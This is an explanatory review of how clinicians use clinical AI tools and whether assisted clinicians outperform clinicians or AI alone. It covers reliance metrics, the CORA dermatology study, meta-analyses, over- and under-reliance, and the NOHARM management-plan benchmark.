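# Clinicians working with AI: what good collaboration requires and whether patients benefit

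## How AI enters clinical work and how its effect is measured

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that has learned from medical images, health records or text and that clinicians use to care for patients. Clinicians are people who diagnose or treat patients, including doctors, nurse practitioners and the clinical officers who provide much of the primary care in East Africa. Computers have advised clinicians for decades, mostly by following fixed rules, such as alerting a doctor who prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to. Newer systems read scans, estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate overnight, or discuss a difficult case in ordinary language. Most leave the final decision to a person, so even a very accurate system may do little for patients if clinicians ignore it or trust it when it is wrong. A system can also score well on written cases without improving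 decisions in a clinic, and better decisions do not always make patients healthier.

### Kinds of system

An image reader analyses a scan or photograph for signs of disease. A typical one marks the areas of a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, that are most likely to be cancer. According to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026), the list kept by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, included 1,039 imaging tools in December 2025, nearly 80% of all the AI devices on it. The list counts products, so it is a poor guide to what clinicians use from day to day.

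Risk predictors estimate the chance that something will happen to a patient. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), a summary of a Stanford-Harvard review of the field, describes one that used continuous readings of pulse and other vital signs from wearable sensors to predict deterioration in hospital patients. It did so as much as 24 hours before the hospital's standard alerts.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that answers questions and writes in ordinary language; ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. The same model can suggest diagnoses, summarise a long record or draft a letter to a patient, which makes it harder to test than an AI image reader that does a single task. Testing is also difficult because, as *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) points out, the same question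 can produce different answers on different occasions, and the wording of the question affects how good the answer is.

Some LLM products search the medical literature and then write an answer with citations. The prominent example is OpenEvidence, designed mainly for clinicians. Handler notes that doctors often adopt such tools without going through their hospital's IT department. Clinicians can check an answer by opening the cited sources, if they have time.

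### How many clinicians use it

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) was answered by 1,692 US physicians in January and early February 2026. Of these, 72% named at least one use of AI, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. This is a better estimate of use than the association's headline figure of 81%, which covers physicians who use AI or are aware of it in their practice and includes another 9% who were unsure what their practice offered.

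Part of the rise may come from changes to the questionnaire, since the association expanded its list of possible uses from 15 to 17 and began to include partly completed forms. The figures are also self-reported and cover only physicians.

Physicians use AI mostly for paperwork and reading. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, reported by 39% of physicians, three times the share in 2024. About 30% used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% used it to summarise charts. Only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, although much of the research literature is about diagnosis. The line between reading and clinical advice is blurry, though, because a doctor who asks for a summary of the standard treatment for a condition while seeing a patient who has it is getting something close to advice about that patient.

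### Working arrangements

The same software can enter a clinician's work at different points. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, found three common patterns in earlier studies of AI-assisted decisions. In the first, the physician receives the AI's answer together with the case and checks it. In the second, the physician judges first and the AI then adds to that judgement, for example by flagging regions of a pathology slide that the pathologist may have overlooked. In the third, the AI helps only when the physician asks.

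Decision support is software that gives a clinician advice or a warning about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Some systems give advice only on request, which avoids interruptions but cannot help a clinician who does not suspect a mistake. Others comment without being asked, like the LLM that Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, ran in the background of consultations. These systems can alert clinicians to mistakes they do not suspect, but they also interrupt, and clinicians who receive many pointless comments may stop reading them.

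The software has more influence when it sorts cases. It ranks them before any clinician has seen them, and the ranking determines which scans radiologists read first or how many radiologists read each scan. An error at this stage can be hard to catch, because the clinician may give little attention to a case marked as low risk. In the remaining arrangement, the AI does a first version of the work, such as interviewing the patient or drafting a discharge summary, and the clinician reviews and signs the result. The clinician then checks work instead of producing it, which takes a different skill and may be duller.

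### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a system that gives yes-or-no answers is right. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag.

Suppose a hospital runs a risk predictor on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system flags 40 of the 50, so its sensitivity is 80%. It leaves 855 of the other 950 unflagged, so its specificity is 90%, and it raises false alarms for the remaining 95. Staff therefore receive 135 alerts, of which 40, or about 30%, are correct. Most of the alerts are wrong, even with this sensitivity and specificity, because most patients do not have sepsis.

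Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, would be misleading here. The predictor is 89.5% accurate, but a program that never raised an alarm would be 95% accurate and miss every case. McKinney and colleagues illustrate this problem with an equally common condition.

Most predictors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms. To compare systems without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

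### From a correct output to a healthier patient

Forty correct alerts do not necessarily help forty patients. *Assessing Technology Success and Failure Using Information Value Chain Theory* (Coiera, 2019) describes the steps from using a system to helping a patient as a chain: a clinician uses the system, receives information from it, changes a decision, and alters the patient's care, and the patient's outcome changes. Some cases drop out at every link. With AI, it helps to add a link at the start, since the output has to be correct before anyone can benefit from believing it. The table follows the imaginary sepsis patients along the chain, using invented numbers.

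| Link in the chain | Patients remaining | What a study could measure |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is developing sepsis | 50 | Frequency of the condition |
| The output is correct | 40 | Sensitivity |
| A clinician sees it | 30 | Alerts opened |
| The clinician believes it and treats earlier | 15 | Time to first antibiotic |
| The treatment works | 9 | Infections cleared |
| The patient does better than without the alert | 3 | Deaths |

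The last two rows differ because six of the nine patients would have recovered even if treatment had begun some hours later. That leaves three lives saved among 1,000 patients.

If the developer improves the model so that it flags 45 of the 50 patients, and nothing else changes, the number of lives saved rises from three to 3.4. If the hospital instead persuades its staff to act on every true alert they see, the number rises to six. Improving the model is therefore not always the best way to improve the result. Each of the 95 false alarms also takes up someone's time, and a clinician who believes one may give a patient drugs that the patient does not need.

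A process measure concerns what clinicians did, such as how soon they gave antibiotics or how good their treatment plan was. A patient outcome is what happened to the patient, such as recovery, hospital admission or death. Process measures are more practical for researchers because trials that use them can need far fewer patients. Suppose the system raises the number of the 1,000 patients who receive early treatment from 20 to 35 and lowers the number who die from 10 to 7. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 1,900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in early treatment, and nearly 15,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference in deaths. McKinney and colleagues add that survival is hard to attribute to an LLM's advice because many other things affect it.

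A good result early in the chain can be mistaken for a good result at the end. Coiera describes a case from before the present wave of AI, in which software reported to cardiac rehabilitation teams on the quality of their care. For every 1,000 quality indicators the teams received, 614 showed poor performance. The teams chose 379 of these for action and dealt with 31, and patients' outcomes did not change. Coiera argues that better software would have made no difference because the teams lacked the means to carry out their decisions. Physicians' opinions of AI also belong near the start of the chain. In the American Medical Association's survey, 76% saw an advantage for their ability to care for patients, which is evidence that they like the tools but only weak evidence that patients benefit.

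An AI tool can be worth having even if it doesn't improve patient outcomes. A program that drafts notes, for example, may be intended only to save time, and it succeeds if it does so while patients fare no worse.

### Study designs

In a vignette study, clinicians, AI systems or both work through written patient cases, and graders score their answers. Everyone faces the same cases, the right answer is usually known, and no patient is at risk. But deciding which facts matter is a large part of the work in a real consultation, and in a vignette the case writer has already done it. Handler reports two findings from 2025 that show how much this can matter. When researchers altered multiple-choice medical questions so that the correct option became "none of the other answers", the accuracy of leading models fell, in some cases by more than a third. Performance also fell when models had to ask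 for information themselves.

Testing on real patients can begin with a silent run, in which the software processes live cases but staff do not see its output. This shows whether the output is correct in that hospital, but not how clinicians would use it.

A randomised trial uses chance to decide who gets the AI, so that the groups otherwise differ only by luck. "Randomised" describes only how investigators formed the groups. For example, a randomised trial can assign doctors to answer vignettes with or without an LLM and involve no patients.

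A cluster-randomised trial randomly assigns whole groups, such as clinics, wards or all the patients of one clinician. This prevents a doctor from applying what they learned from the AI with one patient to another in the comparison group. However, the trial needs more patients, because those at the same clinic tend to resemble each other.

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the investigators set in advance. It suits a tool meant to bring a different benefit, such as fewer hours spent reading scans. A method can pass and still be slightly worse, so the size of the margin matters as much as the result.

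Trials with real patients remain a small part of the literature. A 2025 review of more than 500 studies of medical AI, cited by Handler, found that nearly half used questions styled after medical exams and 5% used data from real patients. Publication is also slow, so many results concern models that have since been replaced. Newer models may well give more correct answers, but busy clinicians will not necessarily notice those answers more often or be better at telling which answers are wrong.

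### Friedman's theorem

The usual argument for giving clinicians AI, and for keeping clinicians involved once they have it, goes back to the informatics researcher Charles Friedman. In 2009 he proposed that a person working in partnership with an information resource is "better" than the same person unassisted, and he called this the fundamental theorem of biomedical informatics. Friedman was stating a goal for the field rather than a proven result, and experiments are needed to determine whether a given system achieves it.

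Friedman's wording does not specify what "better" means, and a clinician may diagnose more accurately without the patient living any longer. It also does not compare the clinician using a computer with the computer alone. That omission hardly mattered for reference databases and drug alerts, because a database could not diagnose a patient on its own, but it matters a great deal for LLMs. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, cites studies in which AI alone did better on complex medical reasoning than people who had access to the same AI, and treats them as evidence against the theorem. But the article states the theorem as a claim that human and computer together will outperform either alone, which is more than Friedman proposed. If doctors score 70% unaided and 75% with an LLM that scores 90% by itself, Friedman's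 version is still true but the stronger one is false.

In *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era*, Payne, Chen and Longhurst (2026) make the stronger claim that a health system which keeps learning and adjusting how people and AI divide the work will outperform humans or AI alone. Their viewpoint article presents no data, and the claim is hard to test because one could always say that a system that fell short had adjusted too little. Researchers now distinguish augmentation, in which the assisted clinician does better than the clinician alone, from synergy, in which the assisted clinician also does better than the AI alone.

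## When a clinician and an AI together can outperform either alone

Whether a clinician does better with an AI than without it depends mostly on the cases where the two disagree. Suppose a clinician answers a set of cases, looks at the AI's answer to each one, and then gives a final answer. The cases fall into four groups, and letters stand for the share of cases in the first three:

- both were right at first (b)
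- only the AI was right (a)
- only the clinician was right (h)
- neither was right

The clinician alone scores b + h, and the AI alone scores b + a. Two rates determine the score of the assisted clinician, meaning the clinician who has access to the AI's output. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of the cases in group a in which the clinician switches to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of the cases in group h in which the clinician keeps the right answer. Assume that clinicians never change an answer when the AI agrees with it, and that they never find the right answer when both were wrong at first. Then:

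Assisted accuracy = b + a × RAIR + h × RSR

Subtracting the clinician's own score, b + h, leaves a × RAIR − h × (1 − RSR). The assisted clinician therefore beats the clinician alone, which is augmentation, if:

a × RAIR > h × (1 − RSR)

In words, clinicians must correct more mistakes by taking the AI's advice than they make by taking it. Subtracting the AI's score, b + a, gives the condition for beating the AI:

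h × RSR > a × (1 − RAIR)

Here clinicians must overrule the AI more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Synergy requires both conditions.

A clinician who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and scores exactly what the AI scores. One who always ignores it scores the same as they would working alone. A clinician who settles disagreements by tossing a coin scores halfway between the two. To outperform both the AI and their own unaided work, clinicians have to switch more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong, so RAIR and RSR must add up to more than 100%. Even that may not be enough if either the clinician or the AI is much more accurate than the other.

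Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved equivalent conditions for yes-or-no decisions. They also derived a general version that drops the assumption about agreement by counting the cases in which people overrule an AI that agrees with them. RAIR and RSR are only one way to measure reliance, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that there has been little research on whether such measures are valid across fields. Researchers can also count RAIR and RSR directly only if clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's, and many clinicians do not work that way.

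### A worked example from dermatology

Chanda, Wies and colleagues published enough detail in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) to check the formula. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then has an LLM answer the question with citations. They used Llama-4 Scout because, of the models a hospital could run on its own computers, it did best on their test questions.

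The researchers registered their plan in June 2026, before collecting any data. They recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries. Nearly half had at least ten years' experience after residency. The physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question unaided, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their original choice. Nobody told them whether CORA was right.

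Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The table sorts the decisions into the four groups. Some of these counts are not in the paper but follow from the figures it gives.

| Who was right at first | Decisions | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician | 48 | 31 |
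| Neither | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

RAIR was 110 out of 171, or 64.3%, and RSR was 31 out of 48, or 64.6%. The formula predicts 473 + 110 + 31 = 614 right answers, or 83.4%, which is six more than the physicians achieved. The prediction is too high because the formula counts every case in which the physician and CORA were both right as a right final answer, but in six of those cases the physician changed to a wrong one.

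Physicians corrected 110 mistakes by following CORA and made 17 by following it, a large net improvement. But CORA alone was still more accurate than the assisted physicians, with 644 correct cases (87.5%). The physicians caught 31 of its mistakes but rejected 61 of its correct answers. Even if they had resisted all its wrong advice, they would have caught only 48 mistakes, still fewer than the 61 correct answers they rejected. To match CORA while resisting wrong advice at the same rate (RSR), they would have needed to correct about 82% of their initial mistakes when CORA was right (RAIR).

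Someone who always picked the right answer when either the physician or the AI had it would have scored 692 out of 736 (94.0%), the maximum for any method that chooses between the two answers. The assisted physicians closed about half of the gap between their unaided score and that maximum.

Few other studies report RAIR, and similar measures can be misleading. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), for example, reports that individual physicians corrected 35.4% to 47.2% of the diagnoses they first got wrong, but those include diagnoses the AI also got wrong. Calculated the same way, the rate for CORA is 51% (110 of 215), so the two groups of physicians behaved more alike than CORA's RAIR of 64.3% would suggest.

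The CORA study had no control group, so some of the gain could have come from physicians taking a second look. That effect was probably small, because physicians corrected none of their 44 wrong answers on questions that CORA also got wrong, although those may have been the hardest questions. A more serious limitation is that the study used only questions for which CORA rated the material it found as sufficient, about 45% of the original bank. CORA would probably do worse in a clinic, where questions aren't screened this way and don't come with a list of possible answers.

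### Citations and the decision to switch

When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted the right answer more often if they judged that at least one citation supported it. They did so in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%) with such a citation, compared with 17 of 50 (34%) without one.

The pattern was a drawback when CORA was wrong and the physician had been right. Physicians kept their correct answers in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when at least one did.

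The physicians had good reason to pay attention to citations. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But a passage can concern the right disease and drug without establishing that the answer is correct. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a passage may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes a wrong answer look verifiable.

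Their data cannot show that the citations caused the physicians to switch. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated the passages more generously. Randomly attaching good and bad citations to right and wrong answers would settle the question. The figures for wrong advice come from just 48 decisions, so although the difference between 92% and 34.8% is too large to put down to chance, its true size could be quite different. Wrong advice can also do harm without citations. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which incorrect LLM recommendations lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points.

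Scepticism about unsupported answers also led physicians to miss correct ones. In disagreements where no citation seemed supportive and one side was right, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25 times. By keeping their own answers, physicians preserved 23 right answers and missed 33. The lack of a supportive citation was a good reason to check CORA's answer more closely, but not to reject it on these questions.

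### What the reviews found

Reviews of other studies also mostly find augmentation without synergy. In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 52 studies in clinical settings using reliability analysis, an engineering method for estimating how often a system made of fallible parts fails. Medical AI improved clinicians' performance, but the pair rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, as the formula would predict if juniors make more mistakes that the AI does not.

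Gains were also larger when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case before seeing the output. Researchers need that initial judgement to calculate RAIR and RSR, so studies that report these rates may understate what assisted clinicians can achieve.

There is less evidence on LLMs specifically. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched the literature up to June 2025 and found ten peer-reviewed studies that met their criteria. They could pool only two or three studies for any one outcome. Clinicians assisted by an LLM did 4.88 percentage points better than clinicians alone on combined scores for diagnosis and management (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 9.12).

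That looks like a modest but real benefit, but the prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would be expected to fall, ran from about 32 points worse to 41 points better. For diagnostic accuracy, the estimate was a 59% relative improvement, but the confidence interval ran from a 92% reduction to a more than thirtyfold increase, and two studies are not enough to say much. In studies that also tested the AI alone, the assisted clinicians did not always beat it.

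The difficulty arises partly because researchers measure different things. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues) reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025 and found no consistent definition of effectiveness. Most of the evidence concerned interpreting diagnostic information.

*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) combined a larger set of 15 studies, with 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations. LLM assistance improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (Hedges' g), which is conventionally considered a small effect. The confidence interval, from 0.12 to 0.29, makes it fairly clear that the average effect is positive, though the size of the effect varied a lot between studies.

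Newer results are also mixed. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among physicians of intermediate rank and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. The senior physicians gained nearly as much, perhaps because even experienced doctors often misdiagnose rare diseases. By contrast, MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, an LLM product certified in the European Union, in which physicians using it diagnosed rheumatic conditions faster but no more accurately.

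The best-known evidence on synergy is older and extends well beyond medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly before LLM chatbots were in common use. The tasks ranged from diagnosing disease to spotting fake hotel reviews. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone on the same scale, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

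The combination of people and AI beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Medical Economics reported an argument, based on the second figure, that adding a physician makes results worse once AI is reliably better at a task.

### Why augmentation is common and synergy rare

Augmentation, where clinicians do better with the AI than without it, is easy to achieve when the AI is good. If the AI is at least as accurate as the clinicians, they improve as long as they accept right advice somewhat more readily than wrong advice. If the AI is much more accurate, they can improve even if they accept right and wrong advice equally readily.

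Synergy is harder to achieve because the assisted clinician has to outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. In the CORA study, the AI was right in 171 disagreements and the physician in 48, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. To outperform the AI alone, physicians would have had to keep their own correct answers at more than 3.6 times the rate at which they rejected the AI's correct answers. They kept 64.6% of their own correct answers and rejected 35.7% of the AI's, a ratio of only 1.8.

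This alone does not explain why the combinations in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues did so much better when people outperformed the AI than when the AI outperformed people. The algebra is symmetrical, so a big lead for either side should make it equally hard for the combination to outperform both. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

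A simpler explanation is that many people are reluctant to change their answers. Suppose a clinician keeps 90% of their right answers when the AI is wrong, but adopts only 40% of the AI's right answers when their own are wrong. Let h be the share of cases that only the clinician would get right working alone, and a the share that only the AI would. The clinician does better with the AI than alone unless h is more than four times a, but outperforms the AI only if a is less than one and a half times h. The same reluctance therefore lets the pair outperform either alone when the clinician is moderately better than the AI, but not when the AI is moderately better.

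Campagner and colleagues published counts from seven clinical datasets that make it possible to check this. In each, clinicians made a judgment before seeing the AI's advice. The AI was real in the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies and simulated by the researchers in the others. The table gives the scores, the RAIR and RSR calculated from the counts, and CORA for comparison, all as percentages.

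| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Assisted clinician | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions on MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 | 16 | 91 |
| Heart tracings | 59 | 70 | 66 | 41 | 86 |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 73 | 83 | 78 | 37 | 85 |
| Inflammatory lesions on capsule endoscopy | 78 | 81 | 80 | 34 | 85 |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83 | 80 | 84 | 34 | 78 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | 77 | 64 |
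| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79 | 78 | 88 | 81 | 90 |
| Dermatology questions (CORA) | 71 | 88 | 83 | 64 | 65 |

Clinicians improved with AI help in all eight. The clinicians and AI together outperformed either alone in only three, the three where clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. The largest gain was on spinal X-rays, but that study involved only seven orthopaedists and 12 images, so the colorectal result, from 21 endoscopists and 504 video clips, deserves more weight.

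In the four datasets where Campagner and colleagues found no synergy, clinicians relied on the AI too little. They rejected at least 85% of its wrong advice, but also between 59% and 84% of its right advice. Campagner and colleagues blame the failures on a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less ready to correct it, but these clinicians were still correcting it. Encouraging them to challenge the AI more would probably have made their results worse.

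The best way to improve collaboration varies by setting. The endoscopists who examined colorectal lesions accepted most of the AI's correct advice, but when the AI was wrong, they abandoned about a third of their own correct answers. They would have gained more from resisting bad advice than from accepting more good advice.

A better model does not by itself make synergy more likely. Suppose CORA made half as many mistakes, with the reduction spread evenly between cases the physician gets right and those the physician gets wrong, and RAIR and RSR stayed the same. By the formula, the assisted physicians' score would rise from 83.4% to 86.5% and CORA's own score from 87.5% to 93.75%, so CORA's lead would grow from about four percentage points to seven. An improvement of this size is realistic, since with GPT-5 in place of Llama-4 Scout, CORA scored 93.0% on the larger set of questions from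 which the researchers drew the physicians' sample. Patients would be better off with the stronger model, even though the assisted physicians would be further from achieving synergy with it.

### Errors that clinicians and AI share

Clinicians who choose between their own answer and the AI's cannot be right when both are wrong. Their accuracy therefore cannot exceed 100% minus the share of cases that both get wrong. That limit depends on how accurate each is and how often they are wrong on the same cases. If a clinician and an AI are each 90% accurate and make their mistakes on exactly the same cases, the limit is 90%, so the AI cannot improve on the clinician's accuracy. The limit rises to 99% if their mistakes are statistically independent, because both are then wrong in 1% of cases, and to 100% if their mistakes never coincide.

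In the CORA study, physicians were wrong in 29.2% of the 736 cases and the AI in 12.5%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 27 cases, and always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have given 96.3% accuracy. Both were actually wrong in 44 cases, which lowered that maximum to 94.0%.

Shared errors also make synergy harder to reach below the ceiling, because they leave fewer AI mistakes that a clinician can catch. When CORA and the physician disagreed, CORA was right 3.6 times as often as the physician. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right about 2.9 times as often.

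Clinicians and AI are likely to make some of the same errors because some cases are hard for both. Amoei and colleagues point to mammography, where the lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. They add that an LLM trained largely on text written by people may pick up the mental shortcuts that mislead doctors. Software engineering researchers found a similar problem in the 1980s when they tested 27 versions of a program, written independently by different people, and saw them fail together much more often than chance would predict.

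Clinicians and LLMs do not make all the same mistakes. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 vignettes in which LLMs' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from other LLMs' errors. A clinician giving a second opinion may therefore catch errors that a second LLM would miss, even if the clinician is less accurate overall.

### Telling right advice from wrong

In every dataset in the table, the assisted clinicians scored below the best score possible from choosing between their own answer and the AI's, so they could have done better with the same AI. One approach is to combine the two judgements with a statistical rule instead of leaving the choice to the clinician. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an international study, led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Germany, in which combinations of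 human and AI diagnoses were the most accurate. This shows that the two sets of answers together contain useful information that neither has alone, but not that a doctor who sees an AI's answer will use it well.

Another approach is to give people better clues about when the AI is likely to be wrong. In an experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), participants received advice from AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better this separation, the more likely participants were to outperform both their unaided selves and the AI. A warning on every answer would not have this effect, because it doesn't show which answers to doubt.

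People may also learn when to trust an AI if they find out whether its advice was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the review by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along, and the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. When the AI gave explanations but participants got no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When participants got both, the combination did better by 0.30, although the range of uncertainty included no benefit.

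None of those experiments varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Such feedback would also be hard to provide in many clinics. A radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and a doctor who sends a patient home often never learns whether the diagnosis was right.

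## Right advice ignored and wrong advice followed

In the CORA study, physicians rejected 61 correct answers from the AI and gave up 17 correct answers of their own. Rejecting correct AI advice is under-reliance. Following wrong AI advice is over-reliance, and the tendency to do so is automation bias. Those physicians lost more than three times as many correct answers to under-reliance as to over-reliance. Under-reliance is harder to notice in practice because a doctor who ignores good advice usually leaves nothing to trace, whereas following bad advice may lead to a prescription that someone can later trace to the software.

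### Two trials of GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial of LLM assistance. In late 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose vignettes with either GPT-4 and their usual references or the references alone. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The trial is now mostly of historical interest because OpenAI has since replaced the model several times.

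Clinicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

That comparison somewhat favors the AI. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, whereas the physicians had no training in writing prompts. GPT-4 also answered only six cases, three times each, so its 16-point lead over the unassisted physicians had a confidence interval of 2 to 30 points. Still, all 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists possible reasons for the result, including poor prompts and a tendency to dismiss suggestions that contradicted a first impression, but notes that the trial tested none of them.

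AI assistance helped physicians more with decisions about what to do next than with diagnosis. Between November 2023 and April 2024, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) tested 92 physicians on five cases that unfolded in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it scored 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. Assistance therefore closed about nine-tenths of the gap between unassisted physicians and the AI, compared with about a ninth in the diagnosis trial.

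Part of this gain came from physicians writing longer answers with GPT-4, since longer answers tended to score higher. The difference fell to 3.7 points after adjustment for length. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. The graders deducted nothing for wrong suggestions, but a separate rating found the potential for severe harm in similar shares of answers with GPT-4 (7.7%) and without it (7.5%).

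Another review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, observes that the two trials' results may differ because of their tasks, their scoring, the information they gave physicians or the way physicians used the model. One plausible explanation is that a treatment plan is a list, so a doctor can add an AI's suggestion without giving anything up, while accepting a different diagnosis means abandoning the first one.

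### The NOHARM study

A newer study tested plans of this kind with a much stronger model. NOHARM is a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) for advice on managing patients. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025; expanded 2026) built it from 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, with details changed to protect the patients.

The researchers listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take in each case, 4,249 in all, and three physicians rated the appropriateness of every action on a nine-point scale. Recommending an inappropriate action, such as prescribing opioids for a simple urinary infection, is an error of commission. Leaving out an appropriate one, such as a urine test for the same patient, is an error of omission. The actions rated least appropriate risk severe harm if the doctor takes them, and those rated most appropriate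 risk severe harm if the doctor omits them.

A plan's score combines two measures. Recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan includes, and precision is the share of its recommendations that are appropriate. Both give a potentially severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one, and a moderate error eight times. The final score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

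The harmonic mean is low if either measure is low, so neither a very short, safe plan nor a long, reckless one can score well.

In April 2026, 101 US physicians in general fields such as internal and family medicine each wrote plans for six of the cases. This was a randomised crossover study, in which every physician worked under all three conditions, with two cases in each:

- conventional resources, meaning internet searches and medical references but no AI
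- a chat window with GPT-5.4, the best-scoring model at the time with the study's prompt
- any resource they liked, including commercial AI tools for clinicians

Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources. Wu and colleagues call the gains modest, and the assisted physicians still scored below leading LLMs working alone. Physicians who actually used AI outscored those who did not by a larger margin, but that comparison is weaker because physicians chose whether to use it, and those who did may have been more thorough to begin with.

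Only 72 of the 101 physicians sent the assistant any messages. They consulted it in 222 cases, averaging 1.8 exchanges per case, so a typical conversation was a question and perhaps one follow-up. Longer conversations were not associated with better plans.

The transcripts also contained many appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their final plans. Some of these omissions may matter little, because the LLM that graded the plans often counted an action as missing if the physician had implied it without writing it down. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might handle in conversation or leave to someone else. The scores therefore probably exaggerate how far physicians trail AI in practice. The comparison between physicians with and without AI is fairer, since both groups faced the same strict grading.

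### Why a combined plan would have scored higher

Wu and colleagues calculated how the physicians' plans would have scored if they had added every recommendation from their conversations with GPT-5.4, without separating good suggestions from bad ones. The combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice in those conversations.

An invented case shows how that is possible. Suppose ten actions are appropriate and equally important. The physician lists five of them and the AI lists seven, with four in common, so a plan that combines their lists has eight. Each also recommends a different inappropriate action, and the combined plan includes both.

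| Plan | Appropriate actions | Inappropriate actions | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 5 | 1 | 50% | 83% | 63% |
| AI | 7 | 1 | 70% | 88% | 78% |
| Combined | 8 | 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

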